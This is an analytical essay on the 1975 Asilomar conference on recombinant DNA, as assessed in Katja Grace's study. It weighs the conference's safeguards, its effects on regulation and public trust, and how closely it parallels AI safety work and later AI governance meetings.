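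This explanation is plausible, but two organisers' memories are weak evidence for "every". Industry may also have given up little by complying at first. Eli Lilly, which made most of the insulin on the market, sent people to the conference, but Berg recalled that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique.

The RAC adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules at its first meeting. As experience accumulated and worries about biological hazards faded, the committee turned to gene therapy, which introduces DNA into patients to treat disease. It had considered 149 gene therapy protocols by December 1996. That year the director of NIH proposed abolishing the committee, but after opposition he cut it from 25 members to 15. NIH renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee in 2019, according to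 *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov.

This history helps to settle whether the rules still applied in 2015, which Berg and Church disagree about. Church cannot be right that every experiment needed the RAC's approval, since a committee of fifteen could not have handled hundreds of millions of them. But Berg's view that the general rules were gone is also too strong. Following the guidelines was still a condition of NIH funding in 2010, and laboratories still routinely followed practices the guidelines had encouraged, such as assigning safety levels and using weakened bacteria. Most experiments no longer faced any real obstacle, and Grace's main text claims no more than that.

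### If the danger had been real

To judge the precautions fairly, Grace imagined two worlds in which the research was much more dangerous. In the first, everything looks the same to the scientists as it did in reality, and she asks whether their actual safeguards would have worked. In the second, the scientists can see the greater danger, and she asks whether they would have done more.

The safeguards would have helped in the first scenario, but Grace could not say how much. She gives the example of laboratories where organisms escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If an escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the precautions cut outbreaks from twelve a year to six, halving the problem. If a single escape would end civilisation, they raise the expected wait from one month to two. At a constant rate, the chance of surviving a year would still be only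 about 1 in 400.

Halving a catastrophic risk can be worth a lot. It achieves little in the example because the escapes are so frequent. Grace did not work through a rarer danger, but if a disaster is expected once in 1,000 years, at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Halving the rate, as the precautions do in the example, reduces that chance to 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%, and lengthens the expected wait by 1,000 years.

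Applying this to Asilomar would require knowing how often organisms escaped. Grace suggested looking at escapes of harmless organisms in the years after the conference, but left that outside her project.

Later laboratory work gives some evidence about biological containment. Roy Curtiss and others weakened *E. coli* by removing genes for making certain nutrients. The laboratory supplied these nutrients, so a bacterium that reached the sewers was supposed to starve. Decades later, Church and his colleagues tested such strains and found that they could survive on material from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open. The weakened strains were therefore hardier than the scientists of the 1970s believed. Church's group had developed a competing method and so had a reason to look for faults in the old one, but their finding came from an experiment, which makes it better evidence than most of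 what people have said about the safeguards. It does not show that the weakened bacteria were useless, since they may still have died much faster than wild ones.

In the second world, the scientists could have moved many experiments into stricter classes. They had already shown that they could refuse some work by deferring a few feasible experiments. But they had no stronger precautions for the experiments already in the top class. Stopping most of the field would have been a far greater sacrifice than pausing a short list of experiments for seven months, so Grace doubted that the success of the pause was much evidence that they could have managed the larger halt. Given the weaknesses in the decision-making, she was not sure that a shared sense of moderate danger, without strong evidence, would have been enough to stop a large part of the research.

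The way the scientists treated risks they knew little about supports her doubt. Richard Roblin recalled an argument on the 1974 committee that the level of concern should depend on what people knew. They had some idea how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium but none how random pieces of DNA would, so by this argument the tumour virus called for more caution. By 1977 David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist, was stressing that nobody had demonstrated any hazard "on the basis of fact". People who reason this way will respond poorly to a danger they have not thought of, though they will respond well to one they can describe.

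### Safer laboratories, public trust and the missing law

The clearest benefit of the conference was safer laboratory practice, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg said that the guidelines forced people to learn safer procedures, though he would not claim that they had saved lives. Church, who had no part in the conference, also told Grace that it increased the emphasis on physical containment, which helped in work on natural pathogens, where the risk had always been greater. Their agreement makes the finding fairly solid, but not all of the improvement was due to Asilomar. NIH reviewers had already begun to flag grants for virus work by people without the right training, and Peterson lists research on tumour viruses among the few areas with mandatory safety standards in 1970.

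The conference's effect on public trust is harder to establish. Berg believed that scientists earned trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work. Yet in March 1977 protesters at a National Academy of Sciences meeting sang "We shall not be cloned", and Science for the People sued NIH for issuing the guidelines without an environmental impact statement. An official at the National Science Foundation reported in 1985 that Singer had sworn off public policy "for 100 years" and that Baltimore was very negative about the aftermath. Baltimore later told Rees, however, that he was proud of the episode. People might have trusted scientists even less if somebody else had raised the alarm, but Berg's opinion is nearly all the evidence for that.

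The scientists avoided a federal law, but not local ones. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for three months, then extended the ban to six months and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The council lifted the ban in early 1977. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria. Members of Congress had introduced two bills by March 1977 and introduced fourteen more over the next few years. Cook-Deegan writes that people thought legislation was inevitable and argued only about what it would contain.

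Congress passed no bill. Berg's explanation, which he called cynical, was that Congress lost interest when Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, began to sell shares and the technology looked profitable. This does not fit the dates well, since the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, places the main struggle in Congress in 1977 and 1978, and Genentech did not go public until October 1980. The promise of cheap insulin could have mattered earlier, as could lobbying against the bills by Singer and other scientists.

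If Berg was even partly right, the conference deserves less credit for averting regulation than Grace gave it, because Congress considered the bills after the guidelines were in place. The publicity may even have helped bring about the bills. One scientist had warned before the conference that the moratorium letter and the meeting were an open invitation to a "burgeoning bureaucracy". On the other hand, opponents of the bills could cite the working rules, and Singer defended the rules in just this way at the Cambridge hearings. The evidence supports little more than the claim that the conference "plausibly averted" regulation.

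The conference may also have had a downside. Baltimore thought worry about altered organisms had probably drawn attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considered the more serious concern for biological weapons. This is one man's impression, and Grace could not say how large the effect was.

Grace left open whether avoiding regulation was good for society, since that depends on who should control such work. The scientists clearly benefited, because people who understood the experiments wrote the rules and NIH could relax them quickly, whereas Congress would have had to amend a law. But everyone else had little say in how much risk to accept, and relaxing rules quickly is good only if the people doing it judge the danger correctly. The organisms turned out to be harmless, so nobody learned how either system would have handled dangerous ones.

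## What one case can tell AI safety, and how the report has been used

A past case can help people judge AI safety work only if it resembles that work in ways that affect the chance of success. Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety work on six features that make an effort look unpromising. Critics thought AI safety work had all six. If successful efforts almost never have all six, that is a reason for pessimism about AI safety work.

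| Feature | Meaning | Present at Asilomar? | Compared with AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The danger is unlike earlier problems | Partly | AI is probably more novel |
| Low scientific concern | Highly credentialed scientists are not very worried | No | AI researchers rarely led the work |
| Complex prediction | The danger is harder to reason about than, say, the basic physics of climate change | Yes | Neither is clearly simpler |
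| Specific solution | The response is of little use if the danger is not real | Mostly | Hard to compare |
| Low feedback | People get one attempt and few signs of whether it is working | Probably | Hard to compare |
| Early action | Work starts fifteen years or more before the expected danger | No | Most AI work was early |

Grace saw reasons why recombinant DNA research might produce a more dangerous mix of new organisms than nature does. Scientists were starting from a narrow set of parent organisms, including cancer viruses and gut bacteria, and could move genes between species that do not naturally exchange them. But doctors would probably have fought a new disease with familiar measures such as gloves and quarantine. There was no obvious policy for some of the scenarios people discussed for AI, such as total unemployment and government by machines.

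Predicting the biological danger took knowledge of bacteria, animal viruses and how infections spread, and few participants knew all three. Some argued from natural selection, others from imagined scenarios or biological mechanisms. Renato Dulbecco, a virologist in London, reasoned that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* would have no advantage in the gut and soon disappear. He concluded that recombinant tumour viruses needed no more precautions than ordinary ones.

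Most of the biologists' response was useful only if the danger was real. The exception was safer laboratory habits, which turned out to be the conference's clearest benefit. This is only weak evidence against work aimed at a specific danger, since such work cannot help when the danger isn't real. AI safety work included both basic research on decision theory, which might be useful even if AI posed no danger, and methods for containing a dangerous system, which would not be.

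Feedback was limited because nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. People can sometimes learn from an intermediate measure instead. In Grace's example, if we are confident that carbon dioxide affects the chance of an ocean current stopping, we can measure carbon dioxide to tell whether we are lowering that chance before the current stops. She found no strong equivalent for recombinant DNA or for AI. The biologists could relax their rules as harmless experiments accumulated, which they had planned to do from the start. They learned from those experiments how dangerous the research was, but not whether the precautions would have stopped a real danger.

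The scientists' high standing was a clear difference. Krimsky wrote that the list of people who signed the call for a moratorium "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology", and three of the five organisers later won Nobel Prizes.

Grace concluded that Asilomar was in many regards "closely analogous" to AI safety work, but her judgments of individual features were weaker than that. Of the four features she counted as similar, she had found two hard to compare and judged AI probably more novel on a third.

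### How far ahead the biologists were looking

Timing was the largest difference, because the biologists were worried about experiments they could already do. Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five years or more away, since they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered some discussion of more distant possibilities, such as gene therapy and crops that fix their own nitrogen, but only as benefits. Church also doubted that people at Asilomar had worried much about risks decades away.

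These are recollections, but the conference's statement supports them. It set out four levels of precaution and a further class of experiments to defer, and all five categories seem to have covered work that was already feasible. It also recommended starting with strict rules and loosening them later, which suggests it was addressing an immediate danger rather than a future one.

Some of the 1975 documents do mention longer-term risks. The working group on eukaryotic DNA warned about factories that would grow very large numbers of altered bacteria to make drugs. But human insulin made this way entered clinical trials in 1980, only five years later. The group also saw extra hazards in using viruses to carry new genes into animal cells, as gene therapy would require, but other researchers had already put foreign DNA into mice. The only other example is the plasmid group's warning about weapons,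 and Grace could not tell how soon its members expected those.

The fifteen-year threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but Asilomar would probably fail a ten-year one too. The guidelines lasted for decades, but that doesn't show that anyone had prepared for a distant danger, because rules against a present danger can also stay in force for a long time.

Asilomar therefore cannot settle the question that prompted the study. The critics suspected that efforts with all six features rarely succeed, and a success by eminent scientists facing an immediate danger is no evidence against their view.

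### What a single case can support

Grace also looked for lessons that do not need such a close match, and stated them cautiously. The first was that informal pressure among scientists can achieve some things well, "in at least one circumstance." One case is enough to refute the claim that scientists never put off promising experiments unless forced to, but it is weak evidence of how often they will do so voluntarily.

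One success is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Seeing one success should raise their average estimate from 50% to 67%, but the middle 95% of their estimates would still run from about 16% to 99%. Asilomar is even weaker evidence than a randomly chosen case would be. Grace studied it because people already cited it as a success, and failed attempts at restraint are probably easier to forget.

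A later case is less encouraging. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a 2015 meeting on editing the genes of human embryos, which Berg helped to organise. It was modelled on Asilomar but gave ethicists a larger role. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos anyway. Informal pressure may hold back nearly everyone in a field and still fail if one person can do the harm alone.

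Grace's second lesson was that academics can take improbable dangers seriously even when nobody has observed them. The biologists could not estimate the probability of a disaster and often called the risks speculative. But the danger was very concrete in other ways. They could describe the organism they feared and how to create it with equipment they already had, and at least one worrying hybrid virus already existed. So Grace said only that Asilomar "may or may not" be a counterexample to the idea that people ignore dangers that are not concrete. The case provides little evidence about how people respond to dangers that are both improbable and hard to picture.

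The third lesson was that a large response can arise with little preparation. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA technology many years ahead, and Baltimore, who would probably have heard of such a prediction, knew of none. Earlier writing on the ethics of genetics made people more receptive, but it was not about this problem.

People still did some preparation, over a shorter period. Grace describes how a public protest might begin with one person persuading a few friends that a problem is worth looking into. Pollack's call to Berg in 1971 fits that description well, and the conference took place less than four years later. The case shows that a field can respond without decades of planning, but it doesn't show that early concern from a few people is unnecessary.

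Grace also listed eleven factors that participants or observers thought had mattered, from the journalists' presence to the fear of lawsuits. One outcome cannot show which were necessary, though the details of the case can rule some out. For example, the moratorium held without the threat of losing NIH money, so that threat was not necessary for a short pause.

### A small field with little money at stake

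Two of the eleven factors, the size of the research community and commercial pressure, are especially important for AI. Writing about biology in 2003, Martin Rees said that a voluntary consensus like the one at Asilomar would be "far harder to achieve", because the community was far larger and commercial pressure had intensified competition. Michigan Public (2025) similarly quotes Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan as saying that only "a very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975 and that putting the experts in a room was appropriate at the time.

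Merck, General Electric and Searle sent scientists to the conference, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. But industry was years behind the universities in using the technique, and it seems to have followed the guidelines once they existed. Commercial interest does not always make people reckless, but it can make a first agreement harder to reach. In a 2008 article that Grace quotes, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to agree with the public on rules as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late."

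Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a game to help explain why competition matters. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. A player who builds loses one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose ten units. If no catastrophe happens and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other.

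Each player then does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, building loses six units on average and holding back loses ten. If the rival holds back, building loses one unit and holding back loses nothing. Grace made up the numbers. With these payoffs, copying is the best choice when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, each player should build regardless of what the other does, and above it, neither should build.

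Within that range, a pause lasts only while each player believes the other will keep to it. The game was not about the biologists, who were competing for scientific credit, but the same kind of trust must have been easier in a field where most of the leading people could meet in one conference centre.

### The comparison in 2026

Grace compared Asilomar with the AI safety work of 2015. Her study doesn't cover 2026, but the same comparison for that year gives a different result because the two main differences she found have shrunk.

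Prominent AI scientists now give some of the warnings themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, signed a 2023 statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Concern already extended well beyond famous scientists by 2022, when Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%.

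Some forecasts also now place the danger much sooner. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI overtaking the best human experts at virtually every task by about the end of 2027. If that is roughly right, safety work that starts now is no longer early action. Work that began in 2015 could still count, even though 2027 is only twelve years later, because Grace's definition depends on when people expected the danger, not when it comes.

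Asilomar has become a better comparison for decisions about AI in the next few years than it was in 2015, but it still doesn't show whether the early work on AI safety was worthwhile.

But AI research is a larger field than recombinant DNA research was in 1975, and it has higher commercial stakes. In 2022 Grace said she had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia alone, more than six times the number of people at the 1975 conference. Companies now build the most capable AI systems, whereas university scientists led recombinant DNA research in 1975. Rees's reasons for doubting that anyone could repeat Asilomar in biology therefore apply at least as strongly to AI.

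### Who has used the study

AI Impacts made the most direct use of Grace's work. Its 2016 page on early action repeated the six features from her study almost word for word and listed four examples: Szilárd's secret patent, his later campaign for secrecy, his and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined nuclear weapons.

Asilomar is not on the list, probably because AI Impacts was collecting cases that fit the six features relatively well. The four that did qualify provide less evidence than four independent cases would, because all of them concern nuclear weapons and three involve the same man. AI Impacts called the novel only a "moderately good example", since people write books for many reasons besides averting a danger. It also assessed only how well the cases fit and left their success for later, so the page does not show whether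 people rarely attempt such efforts or usually fail at them.

Others have cited the study more casually. In one online discussion, a commenter gave the conference as an example and linked to Grace's study for details.

Grace's 2022 essay mentions Asilomar twice. It quotes her Szilárd study in a note but does not name her Asilomar study. The first mention is in a list of valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. One case is enough to support her argument there that restraint is not unheard of, but recombinant DNA is a weak example of drastic delay. Watson, who resented the rules, recalled losing about two years, and insulin made with recombinant DNA was in clinical trials by 1980.

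The second mention is a proposal that AI laboratories agree on precautions for "well-defined future situations, Asilomar Conference style." These might include closer vetting, changing experiments or stopping some research completely. The biologists at Asilomar also matched precautions to types of experiment, but mostly for experiments they could already do. Agreeing in advance on rules for systems that do not yet exist would be harder, and Asilomar does not show that a field can do it.

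### Asilomar as a model for AI

Most debate about Asilomar and AI concerns the conference's reputation more than Grace's findings. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a meeting on AI at the same conference centre. Church, one of Grace's interviewees, was one of the institute's advisers. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues.

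Blue and Hogan argue that this process copied the worst parts of the original. They say it let the people who build a technology define the public debate about it, excluded the public and strengthened industry's control. Their history of the 1975 conference cites Berg, Krimsky and several later critics, but not Grace.

Grace had recorded similar complaints about small groups and narrow agendas, but she treated them mainly as flaws that could lead to bad decisions about safety. Blue and Hogan think excluding the public is wrong in itself, because people should shape technologies according to a shared idea of the public good. They would therefore object even to a closed meeting that chose exactly the right precautions.

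Blue and Hogan's criticism of the principles' wording is persuasive. For example, the principles call for "constructive and healthy" exchanges between researchers and policymakers, but Blue and Hogan point out that conflict is also useful in making policy. They are less reliable on the ideas behind the meeting. They attribute effective altruism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describe it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good, when it is a movement to find the most effective ways of helping others.

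The 2017 meeting also lacked much of what had made the 1975 conference effective. The biologists assigned particular precautions to particular experiments, and NIH then made its rules a condition of funding. The AI principles neither assigned precautions to particular experiments nor set conditions for funding. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* suggests defining an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. The AI meeting does not fit that definition, because no moratorium preceded it.

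Six years later, in March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The leading companies carried on. The people who asked for a pause in 1974 included many of those who would have to stop work, which probably made their request much harder to ignore.

Biologists have reconsidered the model too. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls the 1975 conference "near-mythic" and says its legacy lies more in its approach to self-regulation than in any particular rule. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke there, organised a follow-up in 2000. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that the original model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial conflicts of interest had weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves.

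In February 2025, a fiftieth-anniversary summit at Asilomar took a broader approach, bringing in policymakers, social scientists, entrepreneurs and artists. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that one of its five themes was combining AI and biotechnology. Another was organisms intended for release. An organiser of that discussion argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking in 1975 equated safety with physical containment, which cannot work for an organism designed to live outdoors. That argument somewhat understates the 1975 biologists' interest in weakened hosts, but those were also meant to die outside the laboratory.

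The summit ended without a joint declaration, according to Inf'OGM (2025), a French group that monitors genetically modified organisms. That fits Berg and Baltimore's view that the narrow agenda of 1975 made agreement possible. But the 2025 participants also had no moratorium to end, so they had less need to agree.
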